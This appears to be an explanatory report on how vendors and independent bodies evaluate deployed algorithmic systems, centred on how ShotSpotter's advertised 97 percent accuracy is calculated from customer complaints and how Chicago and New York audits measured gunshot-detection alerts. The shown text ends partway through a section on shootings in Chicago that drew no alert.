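# Vendor-controlled and independent evaluation of deployed AI systems

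## What is being evaluated and who controls the test

Police departments, crime laboratories and other public bodies buy algorithmic systems from private companies. As the systems' users, or deployers, they need evidence of how often the systems are right, and much of it comes from the vendors, the companies that make and sell them. A vendor may run the test itself, pay another firm to run it, or set the terms on which outsiders can examine the product. An evaluation is vendor-controlled when the vendor controls the data, the measure, access to the system or what the public sees, and independent when someone without a stake in the result controls them. Many evaluations fall somewhere between the two.

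People have argued for years about who should control tests of gunshot detection, face recognition and DNA-mixture software. The same argument now applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whose developers are also their vendors. The three older technologies are a good starting point because each does one narrow job, though not all of them are AI in the usual sense. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, testified in January 2024 that forensic algorithms can be based on AI, as in face recognition, or on mathematical models, as in DNA software.

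### From input to output

An acoustic gunshot detection system uses microphones mounted in elevated places across a neighbourhood. Most commercial systems detect the muzzle blast, according to *Gunshot Detection* (Mares, 2022). Sound travels at about 343 metres a second, so it reaches sensors at different distances at slightly different times, and software uses those differences to calculate the location. SoundThinking, the company behind the widely used ShotSpotter system, says this takes at least three sensors around the source. An algorithm then classifies the sound, for example as gunfire, fireworks or a backfiring exhaust. Some systems alert police at that point, within seconds. ShotSpotter adds a human reviewer, and the whole process, from shot to alert, takes less than 60 seconds according to SoundThinking's *ShotSpotter Frequently Asked Questions*. The company, then called ShotSpotter,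 said that its review centre dated from the early 2010s and had significantly improved accuracy (ShotSpotter, 2021). It said in an AP news report that reviewers disagree with the algorithm about 10 percent of the time, so testing the algorithm alone would not evaluate the full system that police buy.

Face recognition software finds a face in an image, converts it into a list of numbers (a template) and compares that template with another to produce a similarity score. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) says the score should not be read as a percentage or a probability, because each developer picks its own scale. One scale runs from 0 to 1, another from 0 to 19,000. The system's owner sets a threshold, often on the vendor's recommendation, and the system reports a match when the score is above it. In one-to-one use, or verification, the software compares a new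 photograph with a single known face, as when a phone unlocks. In one-to-many use, or identification, it searches a whole database. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) also draws this distinction.

A one-to-many search generally has two settings, the number of top matches to return and the threshold, according to the UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025). A casino looking for known cheats would set a high threshold, so that most visitors trigger no match. Criminal investigators usually set the threshold to zero, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2019) treats as the distinguishing feature of an investigative search. The software then returns the most similar faces whether or not the person is in the database. According to GAO's *Forensic Technology* (2021), this list typically has 20 to 100 faces. If the person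 isn't in the database, every candidate is false, and a human reviewer has to reject them all.

Probabilistic genotyping is software for DNA samples that may mix material from several people. A laboratory copies short stretches of the DNA and measures the lengths of the fragments, which vary from person to person. The result is a graph of peaks. One person normally contributes one or two peaks at each tested location, but a mixture piles several people's peaks on top of one another. Small samples bring further trouble, which Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, set out for NIST: a true peak may fail to appear (drop-out), a stray one may appear (drop-in), and the copying process leaves small false peaks near real ones (stutter). Laboratories set an analytical threshold, a height below which a peak does not count. The software weighs the combinations of genetic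 profiles that could have produced the graph and outputs a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(DNA evidence | the person contributed) ÷ P(DNA evidence | an unknown, unrelated person contributed instead)

A ratio of 1,000 means that the evidence is 1,000 times more probable if the person contributed than if a stranger did. A ratio below 1 means that the evidence is more probable if a stranger contributed. People use judgement before the calculation as well as after it, since the result depends on the statistical model, the assumed number of contributors and the exact pair of propositions. Forensic scientists therefore speak of "assigning" a likelihood ratio, as Butler and colleagues note, and two competent people may assign different values to the same evidence.

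### Scoring the output

To score a system, an evaluator needs ground truth, the known correct answer for each case. To see how the usual measures use it, suppose a city district has 100 outdoor shootings and 2,000 other loud bangs in a year. A detector sends alerts for 90 of the shootings and 100 of the other bangs.

The detector's detection rate (also called recall), the share of real events that it catches, is 90 out of 100 shootings, or 90 percent. Its false positive rate, the share of non-events that set it off, is 100 out of 2,000 harmless noises, or 5 percent. Its precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, is 90 out of 190, or about 47 percent, so more than half of its alerts send police to a harmless noise.

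Now move the same detector to a quieter district with 10 shootings and the same 2,000 bangs. It catches 9 shootings and still raises 100 false alerts. Nothing about the detector has changed, yet precision drops to 9 out of 109, about 8 percent. In general, with detection rate *d*, false positive rate *f* and a share *p* of real events among all the sounds,

precision = *dp* ÷ (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

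and as *p* shrinks, the false alerts swamp the true ones. A stricter threshold can push precision back up, at the price of missed shootings:

| Invented case | Shootings | Other bangs | Shootings caught | False alerts | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy district | 100 | 2,000 | 90 | 100 | 90% | 5% | 47% |
| Quiet district | 10 | 2,000 | 9 | 100 | 90% | 5% | 8% |
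| Busy district, stricter threshold | 100 | 2,000 | 70 | 20 | 70% | 1% | 78% |

Which threshold is right depends on how harmful a missed shooting is compared with a wasted trip. The National Academies make the same point about face recognition thresholds.

"Accuracy" is more ambiguous than any of these measures. If it means the share of all sounds that the detector classifies correctly, the detector is 95 percent accurate in both districts, including the one where 92 percent of its alerts are false. A detector that never issued an alert would be 99.5 percent accurate in the quiet district. A buyer therefore can't interpret the 97 percent accuracy that ShotSpotter advertised without knowing the formula. The company also calculated its "false positive rate" as a share of reported gunfire incidents, whereas the standard measure is a share of harmless sounds.

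Base rates matter for DNA evidence too. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a person contributed to a DNA sample, given the evidence, equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If the prior odds are 1 to 10,000 and the ratio is 1,000, the odds become 1 to 10, so the person probably did not contribute. A juror who treats a ratio of 1,000 as near-certainty ignores the prior odds. GAO likewise warns that the ratio is not the probability that a person's DNA is in the mixture, and adds that a true contributor can get a low ratio if the sample is degraded or very small.

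Ground truth is much easier to obtain for some technologies than for others. Testers of face recognition can use photographs of people whose identities they already know. A DNA laboratory can run a validation study, which tests a method on samples of known composition, by mixing DNA from known donors. The tester then knows who contributed, but has no reference value for the likelihood ratio, because it depends on the model and the assumptions. Gunshot detection is the hardest of the three to test because nobody has a complete list of the shots fired in a city, and Mares concedes that the exact error rate can be difficult to establish in real use. Officers who find no casing, victim or witness may have answered a false alarm, or they may have missed the evidence. An evaluator who counts only confirmed shootings (alerts for which police found evidence or witnesses of gunfire) as correct will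 tend to get a low figure for precision, while one who counts every alert as correct until a customer complains will tend to get a high one.

### Five points of control

According to GAO, vendors test their own forensic software during development, police agencies and laboratories test it before use, and NIST runs comparative tests. Whoever runs the test, a vendor can influence the result without falsifying anything, because it may control the test data, the measure, the version tested, the testers' access and what is published.

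The choice of test data can determine a system's score almost by itself. Face recognition does very well on passport-style portraits and much worse on blurred footage from a badly placed camera, so a vendor that chooses the images largely controls the score. Developers who have seen the test data can also tune their product to it. Evaluators usually guard against this by using sequestered data, which developers have never seen.

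Choosing a measure includes deciding which events count. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) records that ShotSpotter's error reviews exclude gunfire indoors or outside the coverage area because the system is not meant to detect it. An engineer could defend that exclusion, but it is less obviously right for a city council that wants to know what share of all shootings the system will catch. Similarly, a face recognition vendor could report how often the right person comes first in the list of matches and leave out what happens when that person isn't in the database.

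The product that earned a good score may not be the version a police department runs, because software changes and customers don't always install updates. GAO found that vendors had submitted algorithms to NIST's 2012 test of fingerprint-matching software without product names or version numbers, and NIST could not report whether police were using the software it had tested. A score may also not apply to the product in use if the threshold has changed, even when the code is the same.

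An evaluator's access to a system limits the kinds of faults they can find. With black-box access, they can only supply inputs and observe outputs. White-box access also lets them inspect the source code or, for an AI model, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and activations (the values it computes while handling an input). In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), a murder defendant asked the Appellate Division of the state's Superior Court for the source code of a DNA program, which the vendor held as a trade secret. The court distinguished between two things that an evaluation should establish: whether the method is scientifically valid and whether the software implements it correctly. A program can implement a sound equation incorrectly, and a published description of the equation won't reveal the error.

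A vendor that controls publication can undermine an otherwise independent evaluation. *Police Technology*, by the Illinois Criminal Justice Information Authority, a state agency, describes how ShotSpotter owned the data from its sensors and leased access to police departments, under agreements that might bar them from releasing the data to the public. Under such terms, a department could admit a problem privately but be unable to release the evidence.

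An evaluator can be independent of the vendor on some of these points but not on others. Edgeworth Economics, an outside consulting firm, did its own calculations, but SoundThinking commissioned the audit, supplied the data and had already decided which customer complaints were genuine errors. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Frequently Asked Questions* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) describes NIST's face recognition programme, in which the agency holds the photographs, chooses the error rates and publishes the results, while the developer decides which algorithm to submit and provides it as a black box. Both count as outside evaluations, but they differ a good deal in how much a buyer has to take on trust from the vendor.

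### Accuracy, use and outcome

A correct output does not guarantee that the deployer uses it well or, even then, that anyone is better off. People often confuse accuracy, use and results, usually by citing evidence on accuracy in a debate about results. For gunshot detection, ICJIA treats sensor accuracy, the number of police dispatches and the level of gun crime as separate subjects. An alert can correctly identify a shot and its location, and officers can still arrive after everyone has left.

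According to the National Academies, how often a facial recognition system makes errors depends on its design, while the consequences of those errors depend on how people use it. The software may rank the right person third on a list of fifty, and a hurried reviewer may pick the face at the top. If the right person isn't on the list, a careful reviewer may reject all fifty faces. The reviewer's decision wouldn't change the algorithm's score in either case.

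A laboratory may use DNA software to assign a sound likelihood ratio, and a lawyer may then wrongly present it as the probability of guilt. Even a correct conclusion about whose DNA is on an object does not establish how it got there. Butler and colleagues treat these as separate questions because people can transfer DNA to an object in ways unrelated to the crime.

Each question needs different evidence, which different parties often hold. A test of accuracy needs ground truth. A study of use needs the deployer's records, such as dispatch logs, search histories and reviewers' decisions, which the vendor may not have. A study of outcomes needs an estimate of what would have happened without the system, perhaps from similar neighbourhoods that have no sensors. Neither a fall in gun crime nor a lack of change after a city installed gunshot detection would show whether the alerts were correct.

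## How ShotSpotter's 97 percent accuracy figure was produced

ShotSpotter's vendor, SoundThinking, has advertised for years that the system is 97 percent accurate and has a false positive rate of 0.5 percent. Both figures are based on counts of complaints. According to SoundThinking's *The ACLU Was Wrong About ShotSpotter® Technology*, a reply to an article by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the accuracy rate is "derived directly from police department customer feedback". In practice, it reflects how often police reported an error and the company agreed.

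### From alert to percentage

The calculation starts with the number of published alerts, which are alerts a reviewer has released to the police. The company counts these in its own systems. It published 291,726 in 2021, according to Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), the second of three audits the company commissioned.

Police customers then report possible errors. An officer may find that an alert was for a firework, or a department may hear about a shooting from a 911 caller and notice that it got no alert. The company opens a ticket for each report, reviews the incident and rules on it. It may accept that there was no gunfire (a false positive), that its sensors picked up gunfire but it sent no alert (a false negative), that the sensors picked up nothing (a missed incident), or that it placed the gunfire more than 25 metres from where it happened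 (a mislocated incident). It may reject the report because the customer was wrong or because the system isn't meant to detect that kind of gunfire, such as shots from small-calibre weapons. Edgeworth gives the calibre limit as 25 mm, a cannon's calibre, but presumably meant .25 calibre, the limit in New York's contract.

The last step is a division. Edgeworth did not print its formula, but SoundThinking's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims*, a rebuttal of a group that campaigns against ShotSpotter, describes the one in the company's contracts. The company divides false positives and false negatives by the number of alerts plus false negatives. That gives an error rate, so accuracy is the remainder:

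accuracy = 1 − (accepted false positives + accepted false negatives) ÷ (published alerts + accepted false negatives)

Accuracy is roughly the share of alerts without an accepted error, so an alert that nobody disputes counts as correct. Officers who find no casings or witnesses can't show that the alert was false, so they have little to report. In New York, police confirmed only 8 to 20 percent of alerts as shootings in the months that city auditors sampled. The formula would count each unconfirmed alert as correct unless someone complained.

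The effect on the false positive rate depends on how many false alerts customers report:

true share of false alerts = reported share ÷ fraction of false alerts that customers report

Edgeworth put the share of alerts that police reported as false at 0.36 percent for 2019 to 2021. If police report every false alert, that is also the true share. If they report one in ten, the true share is 3.6 percent, and if they report one in a hundred, it is 36 percent. The company's data are compatible with all three, because an unreported false alert looks the same in the records as an alert for a real shooting.

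All accepted errors together came to 2.31 percent over those three years, so only about one in six was a false alarm. The others were shootings that the system missed, dismissed or put in the wrong place. ShotSpotter may raise few false alarms, but the same pattern could arise simply because a police department is more likely to notice a shooting with a victim and no alert than to remember an alert that led to an empty street corner.

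Customers can't report every missed shooting either. The company says that 80 to 90 percent of gunfire is never reported to 911, and if that is right, police will seldom hear about a shooting that the sensors also missed. Its source is a Brookings Institution study that used ShotSpotter data. Campaign Zero objected that such estimates assume every alert is a gunshot. SoundThinking answered that "virtually every ShotSpotter alert actually is a gunshot", and cited the 97 percent accuracy rate as evidence. This reasoning is close to circular, because the company uses unreported gunfire to explain why so many alerts have no matching 911 call, and then uses the accuracy rate, which depends on customers not reporting errors, to show that the unreported gunfire was real.

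In defense of relying on customer feedback, the company says that police normally notify it of errors but don't confirm correct alerts. It adds that police have a financial reason to report errors, since their fees fall if accuracy drops below 90 percent. This does give departments an incentive, but they have to spend staff time building a case to benefit from it. Campaign Zero had also alleged that Chicago reported no false positives for six months in 2021. The company labelled the criticism "Not true" but did not address Chicago's reporting.

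### What Edgeworth checked

Edgeworth published its first audit, covering 2019 and 2020, in July 2021. It found an accuracy of 97.59 percent and a false positive rate of 0.41 percent. Edgeworth Analytics announced the audit together with a second report, which criticised a study of ShotSpotter by the MacArthur Justice Center, a legal organisation at Northwestern University. The announcement described ShotSpotter's claims as "consistent with data based on actual customer feedback", which is more modest than the advertised claim.

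The 2022 audit added a year of data and reported 97.69 percent accuracy for 2019 to 2021. The auditor's sister firm, Edgeworth Economics, published a third audit in May 2023 that added data from 2022.

| Year | Published alerts | Accuracy according to Edgeworth |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 146,804 | 97.42% |
| 2020 | 233,966 | 97.70% |
| 2021 | 291,726 | 97.82% |
| 2022 | 270,367 | 97.63% |

For each audit, the company gave Edgeworth the number of alerts by location, customers' error reports with the company's ruling on each, and several of the monthly scorecards it sends to customers. Edgeworth compared the scorecards with the underlying data and concluded that the data appeared complete and accurate. Because the company had produced both, the comparison could reveal missing records or arithmetic errors, but not whether the company had ruled correctly on an error report. Edgeworth lists no audio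 recordings or police case files among its data, and it did not publish how many error reports the company had rejected.

The 97 percent figure also counts alerts sent to customers from whom the company expected no feedback, such as new clients, pilot programmes and departments that were ending their service. These customers received about 12,000 of the roughly 672,000 alerts from 2019 to 2021. Counting their alerts as evidence of accuracy is odd, although leaving them out lowers the figure only slightly, to 97.66 percent.

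Edgeworth recognised that silent customers could distort the result, and tested for it. It ranked customers by how intensively they reported possible errors, then removed those at or below the 5th percentile and, in a stricter version, the 10th. It called this "an extreme test". The lowest result was 96.65 percent, for 2019, and accuracy never fell by as much as one percentage point. In another version, Edgeworth kept these customers but assumed that they complained as often as the customer at the 5th or 10th percentile, and treated all the added complaints as valid. Accuracy again fell by less than one percentage point.

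These results rule out the explanation that the score is high only because a few departments report unusually few errors, but nearly all departments could still be under-reporting. Suppose ten cities each receive 1,000 alerts, of which 300 are false. Eight cities report 10 false alerts each and two report none. The reported accuracy is 99.2 percent. Without the two cities that reported none, it is 99.0 percent. The figure barely changes, so it looks robust, but only 70 percent of the alerts are correct. To find the missing errors, Edgeworth would have needed a source other than complaints, such as a random sample of undisputed alerts investigated by someone outside the company.

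Edgeworth also reported that the accuracy rates in these tests did not differ significantly from the overall rate. A significance test accounts for chance variation, which is a small concern with hundreds of thousands of alerts, but not for a bias that affects all the data.

A footnote in the 2023 audit also appears to give 276,132 alerts in 2022 for the customers from whom the company expected feedback, which is more than the 270,367 that the main text gives for all customers. The discrepancy may be a typing error, and it hardly affects the percentage, but readers can't resolve it without the data.

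### The New York contract

New York City's contract uses a different formula, and the difference is easy to miss because the company calls both results "accuracy". When the police department (NYPD) renewed the contract in 2021, it added a performance standard: the system should detect 90 percent of outdoor gunfire in the coverage areas and locate it within 25 metres. Guns with silencers and small calibres don't count. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, which the city's chief financial officer published in June 2024, sets out the calculation:

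performance rate = published alerts ÷ (published alerts + missed incidents + false negatives)

The company supplies the number of published alerts, and the NYPD tells the company about missed incidents and false negatives. In February 2022, Manhattan had 105 alerts, 25 missed incidents and 5 false negatives, so the rate was 105 ÷ (105 + 25 + 5), or 78 percent. The target took effect in March 2022, but the auditors applied the formula to earlier months too. Manhattan missed the target in 30 of the 41 months from August 2019 to December 2022.

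The formula resembles a detection rate, but it uses published alerts in place of detected shootings. The two counts are equal only if every alert is correct. A false alert adds one to both the top and bottom of the fraction, which raises the score.

If the company had sent Manhattan another 200 alerts that February, all of them false, the rate would have been 305 ÷ 335, or 91 percent, and the system would have passed. A borough reaches the target when it has at least nine alerts for every shooting that the police know the system missed or dismissed. With 30 such shootings, Manhattan needed 270 alerts, 165 more than it had, and the contract did not require the additional alerts to be correct. The comptroller did not accuse the company of padding its alerts, but a vendor under pressure could meet this target by lowering its threshold for sending alerts, even if almost all the additional ones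 were false.

SoundThinking denies that it escapes liability for false alerts and says its contracts count both false positives and false negatives. The formula it describes is better than the one the comptroller found in New York, but it still depends on customers to report false alerts, as the data from the same month show. The table counts missed incidents as false negatives and is based on the assumption that the NYPD reported no false positives among the original 105 alerts.

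| Manhattan, February 2022 | New York formula | Formula that counts reported false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 105 alerts, as recorded | 78% | 78% |
| 200 invented false alerts added, none reported | 91% | 91% |
| 200 invented false alerts added, all reported | 91% | 31% |

When nobody reports the false alerts, the two formulas give the same answer.

In a July 2024 letter to the comptroller, the company's chief executive, Ralph Clark, called the audit "gravely flawed" and argued that it measured the wrong thing, because what matters is whether the system alerts police to gunfire quickly and saves lives (SoundThinking, 2024). He focused on the audit's use of confirmed shootings and its comparison of response times, and did not defend the omission of false alerts from the formula. He fairly noted that New York's standard is stricter because it scores each borough separately, so a good result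 in Brooklyn can't offset a bad one in Manhattan, whereas other cities normally score their whole coverage area.

Clark attached a table of monthly "accuracy" rates by borough. Most are above 90 percent, though the table includes the 78 percent for Manhattan. He wrote that the rates were consistent with the 97 percent in Edgeworth's audits. But Edgeworth counted accepted false positives as errors and the New York formula does not, so agreement between the two is weak evidence of how many alerts were false.

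The contract's penalties are modest. If the company misses the target in a borough for at least two months of a quarter, it refunds two weeks of that borough's fees. From the second quarter of 2022 to June 2024 it refunded $90,756, about half a percent of the fees for that period at the annual rates in Clark's table. Even if it missed the target that often in every borough every quarter, it would lose about 15 percent of its fees.

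### Who decides what a sound was

SoundThinking's human reviewers judge the sound before any customer can complain. They replay the audio, study the waveform and look at how many sensors picked up the sound and from which direction. The company stresses that the reviewers, not the machine-learning software, make the final decision.

The company also says that its reviewers train for two months and must identify gunfire with 99 percent accuracy to qualify, and that it holds each of them to 99.9 percent accuracy every month. It does not explain how it determines the correct answers for the monthly figure. If it uses recordings of known origin, it has the kind of test data that outsiders have asked for, but if it uses customer feedback, the monthly figure has the same gap as the 97 percent figure.

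ShotSpotter can change a sound's classification after the review, sometimes because the police ask. According to the ACLU's *Four Problems with the ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection System*, a ShotSpotter expert admitted at a 2016 trial that the company had reclassified a sound from a helicopter to a bullet at a police department's request. The expert said that such changes happen "all the time" because the company trusts its police customers to be honest.

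This kind of change is not necessarily a problem for the accuracy statistics. A police department may know about a shooting that the system classified as a helicopter, and correcting the record adds a false negative, which lowers the company's score. The change is much more troubling in a criminal trial, where a prosecutor may present a ShotSpotter record as machine evidence supporting the police account, when that account is the reason the record shows a gunshot. The ACLU adds that the company uses officers' reports as ground truth when it trains its algorithm.

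Clark told the ACLU that reports of the company "changing its story" had confused the alert, which the company sends within a minute, with the detailed forensic report for court, which takes an engineer eight hours on average. It would be surprising if the slower analysis never corrected the faster one. The company also says that neither police nor prosecutors have any input into the forensic reports. This answers the general charge of tailoring evidence for court, but the company does not mention the helicopter testimony in its published reply to the ACLU.

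In a better-known allegation, news reports said that the company had moved the location of the gunfire in the case of Michael Williams. Williams spent about a year in a Chicago jail on a murder charge before prosecutors conceded that they had too little evidence. SoundThinking replies that court records show the same location in the original alert and the later forensic report, and that AP and Vice retracted the claim. Its article on the ACLU uses the looser phrase "retracted, corrected, or clarified" for a longer list of outlets. In its account of the arrest, the company also points out that the arrest report does not mention ShotSpotter. The expert's 2016 testimony is therefore better evidence of reclassification than the Williams case.

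### The missing controlled test

A controlled test would not depend on complaints. Testers would fire a gun or make another loud noise at a known place and time, then check how the system responded. *The need for rigorous software verification and validation of ShotSpotter* (Matthews, Murray and Dean, 2022) argued that the company had never shown such results for realistic city conditions. Jeanna Matthews is a computer scientist at Clarkson University, and Kevin Murray and Ronald Dean work at TestPros, a software verification firm.

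They criticize the Edgeworth audits, arguing that customers see few of the missed shootings and may not report the false alerts they do see. They also cite a document from a court case in which an April 2021 subpoena sought all live-fire or similar validation tests of the system in Chicago. A company vice president replied that nobody had carried out such testing in any police district as part of the service, and that "No documentation or materials exist."

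The reply covers only Chicago, so the company may have fired test shots elsewhere. But Chicago was a large deployment in a difficult acoustic setting, where buildings and fences reflect and bend sound, and traffic and construction add noise. The system may work less well in some neighbourhoods than in others, as the company found in Harlem, where it blamed missed gunfire on noise, dense buildings and the type of construction.

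Matthews and colleagues' argument is weaker when they estimate the errors themselves. They note that Chicago police found no evidence of a gun crime after 45,620 of 50,176 alerts in 2020 and the first half of 2021, and infer that most false positives go unreported. The police data can't establish this, because a person can fire a gun and leave nothing for the police to find. They also cite common sense as a reason to doubt a false positive rate of 0.41 percent. They show that the figure lacks support, but they don't establish the true figure.

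As a remedy they propose IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software and other systems from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. It requires more rigorous testing where an error could do more harm. ShotSpotter belongs near the top of the scale, in their view, because it sends armed officers to a scene and produces evidence for trials. At the highest level, testers should normally be independent in three ways:

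- Technical independence means that the testers had no part in developing the system and form their own understanding of it, with their own tools.
- Managerial independence means that they choose what to test and how, and can report their findings without the developer's approval.
- Financial independence means that someone other than the developer controls their budget.

By this standard, Edgeworth had some technical independence but no financial independence, because ShotSpotter paid for the audits. Matthews and colleagues would also not count police departments as independent testers, since a department that has bought a system shares the vendor's interest in having it accepted. They recommend an independent review of the source code as a first step. This review could reveal programming errors, but only a test with real sounds would produce a detection rate or a false positive rate.

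Campaign Zero made the same complaint, that ShotSpotter had never published validation results. SoundThinking called this untrue and cited Edgeworth's audits and its own 99 percent customer retention rate. Neither the audits nor the retention rate is a validation test. A department may renew its contract because it values fast alerts, even if it doesn't know how many are false.

The ACLU reported in 2021 that the company had turned down a request from IPVM, a security technology research publication, to test its system. IPVM then reviewed the public evidence and concluded that the data did not allow a definitive estimate of false alerts, but that the problem was probably much greater than the company suggested. In its reply to the ACLU, the company gave no reason for refusing IPVM, but said it had volunteered for a privacy audit by New York University's Policing Project and had adopted nearly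 all the recommendations. That audit did not test whether the system can tell a gunshot from a firework.

### The claim in 2025 and 2026

There is little sign that the method has changed since the last of these audits. Edgeworth's most recent published audit appears to be the one from May 2023, so the evidence for the 97 percent figure ends with 2022. SoundThinking relied on the same four years of data when it responded to a letter about ShotSpotter that had been sent to the US Department of Homeland Security. It described 90 percent as its contractual commitment and 97 percent as its "actual accuracy rate".

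SoundThinking's public case now gives more prominence to figures other than the share of alerts that are correct. In November 2026, *Gunshot Detection Technology*, the company's web page for answering critics, highlighted 30 percent faster emergency medical response, 78 percent more shell casings recovered and 35 percent more precise gunshot locations. This is at most a change of emphasis, since Clark had already argued in 2024 that saving lives was the right measure, but it moves the dispute to different evidence. *ShotSpotter Fails on Its Own Claims* (Blake, 2026) judged the Detroit system against the company's website claims about response and evidence, and argued that it failed to meet them.

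Outside evaluators still use some of the vendor's records. For a study of Fayetteville, North Carolina, that ran to March 2025, Duke University researchers combined 911 calls and public city data with ShotSpotter's internal "Ground Truth Tracking Workbook", according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Wilson Center Releases Independent Evaluation of Fayetteville’s ShotSpotter Installation*. The city commissioned the study, so ShotSpotter did not control the analysis.

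Chicago may soon have to choose its own measure of accuracy. The city stopped using ShotSpotter more than two years ago and was revising plans for a trial of gunshot detection technology in November 2026, according to CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*. Later that month, the City Council gave the chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract for a replacement or explain the delay, Lum (2026) reported in *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*. A new contract would let the city count false alerts against the vendor and have someone other than the vendor investigate a sample of undisputed alerts.

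## What city audits and outside studies found about gunshot detection

City auditors and researchers have checked gunshot detection using police records of what officers found after each alert, rather than relying on complaints to the vendor. These records give a minimum for precision, the share of alerts that are correct, because some alerts clearly led police to a shooting. They are less useful for setting a maximum, because officers usually find nothing that shows whether a gun was fired.

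### Chicago's review of 50,176 alerts

*The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), by Chicago's Office of Inspector General, a city watchdog, covers alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. The office obtained the emergency dispatch database, which gives each alert an event number and should also contain a code for the outcome. It also obtained the police department's reports of investigatory stops, in which officers briefly detain someone on suspicion.

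Police responded to 50,176 alerts in those 17 months. The database had an outcome for 41,830 of them, and 4,556 of those outcomes were crimes that probably involved a gun.

| Recorded outcome | Alerts | Share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Crime probably involving a gun | 4,556 | 9.1% |
| Other crime | 948 | 1.9% |
| No crime recorded | 36,326 | 72.4% |
| Outcome missing | 8,346 | 16.6% |

Gun crimes were therefore 9.1 percent of all alerts, or 10.9 percent of the alerts with an outcome.

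Neither figure measures the system's precision. Officers closed 29,480 alerts with the catch-all code "Other Police Service", which could cover a firework as well as a real shot that left no trace. A gun-crime code doesn't prove the alert was right either, because officers responding to a false alert may stop someone nearby who has an illegal gun. Of the 4,556 cases, 239 had a code for unlawful possession of a handgun. The office also counted all 242 homicides, although about one in ten homicides in Chicago in 2020 was not a shooting.

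Duplicates are a smaller problem. The office counted up to 8,379 alerts that dispatchers had tagged as duplicates. Removing them all would have raised the 9.1 percent only to about 10.9 percent, even if none had a gun-crime code.

The office examined what police responses to the alerts produced, not whether the sensors could recognize gunfire. It described the system's operational value as a matter of weighing its benefits against the three-year, $33 million contract, officers' time, and the risk of sending officers to a scene with little idea of what they would find. The office concluded that the available data did not clearly demonstrate a law enforcement value. It attributed this partly to the police department's records, which were too poor to match many alerts with what officers did next.

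Only 1,056 alerts, or 2.1 percent, shared an event number with a stop report, and officers recovered a gun in 152 of those cases. The office then searched the other stop reports for mentions of ShotSpotter and read a sample of 72. In ten of them, officers cited how often alerts occurred in the area as a reason for stopping someone or for how they handled the stop. Because the sample came only from reports that mentioned ShotSpotter, it can't establish how common the practice was. Still, it shows that false alerts can do harm after officers have left the scene, since each one adds to a neighbourhood's total, which an officer may later use to justify searching a passer-by.

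SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* objects to critics who treat every alert without physical evidence as false. It points out that a shooter may pick up the casings, witnesses may leave, and officers may have little time to search. This objection is fair, but the company also argues that an alert is itself "digital evidence" of gunfire. An alert comes with a recording that someone could examine independently. But if the alert itself counts as proof that it was correct, no police record could ever show that it was wrong.

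### New York's range of 13 to 95 percent

New York's records are more informative because they separate alerts that police judged false from those that police couldn't resolve. The New York City Comptroller found that police responded to 940 alerts in June 2023. They confirmed 122 as shootings, judged 47 unfounded (firecrackers, for example) and could not confirm the other 771.

If *q* is the share of the unconfirmed alerts that were real gunfire, then

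precision = (122 + 771*q*) ÷ 940

and *q* could be anything from 0 to 1.

| Share of unconfirmed alerts that were real | Precision |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| A quarter | 33% |
| Half | 54% |
| Three quarters | 74% |
| All | 95% |

Critics and supporters of ShotSpotter often cite figures that treat unresolved alerts as all false or all correct. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* quotes the comptroller, Brad Lander, as saying that "false positives" sent police to car backfires and other loud noises nearly 87 percent of the time. His auditors had found that police judged only 5 percent of alerts to be unfounded, while another 82 percent were unresolved. SoundThinking, which sells ShotSpotter, counts an alert as correct unless a customer disputes it.

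Even at the top of the range, which counts only the 47 unfounded alerts as false, the false alert rate is 5 percent, ten times the 0.5 percent the company advertises. One month in one city can't disprove an average for all customers, and June may be a bad month because people set off fireworks before July 4. Officers can also be wrong to call an alert unfounded. But the advertised rate depends on police reporting false alerts to the company, and the police's own records here contain far more of them than that rate would predict.

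The NYPD argued that confirmed shootings were the wrong measure because its tracking report includes only what officers learn at the scene. Detectives may find a casing or a video later, so the actual number may be higher. The auditors replied that nobody could test this because the NYPD doesn't update the record when new evidence appears. The NYPD also said it was open to a better performance standard but that the auditors had not proposed one. The auditors had recommended more meaningful standards but had not supplied a formula.

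Officers spent an average of 32 minutes on each unconfirmed alert and 20 minutes on each unfounded one. This added up to about 427 hours that month, which the comptroller called a potential waste. Whether the time was wasted again depends largely on *q*, because an officer who searches for casings after a real shooting is doing useful work even if the search fails.

Police took an average of 3 minutes 50 seconds to reach the scene after an alert, compared with 5 minutes 28 seconds after a 911 call about shots fired outdoors. This 98-second difference is much smaller than the five-minute difference in earlier public figures. The NYPD answered that the comparison leaves out the time a witness takes to call 911. A study in Kansas City, Missouri, led by Northeastern University criminologist Eric Piza, gives this argument some support. Alerts there came a median of 93 seconds before the first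 911 call (Piza, 2024, *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago*). If witnesses in New York are about as slow to call, the system's advantage there would be roughly three minutes.

### Shootings with no alert in Chicago

None of these figures measures the detection rate, the share of real gunfire that the system catches. In 2024, two news organisations, South Side Weekly and Type Investigations, tried to estimate this rate for Chicago by starting with the city's crime data instead of the alerts. They took the homicides, non-fatal shootings and reckless firearm discharges that police recorded in the coverage area from January 2023 to August 2024, excluding those that happened indoors or in a vehicle. They then looked for an alert within half a mile and one hour of each incident.

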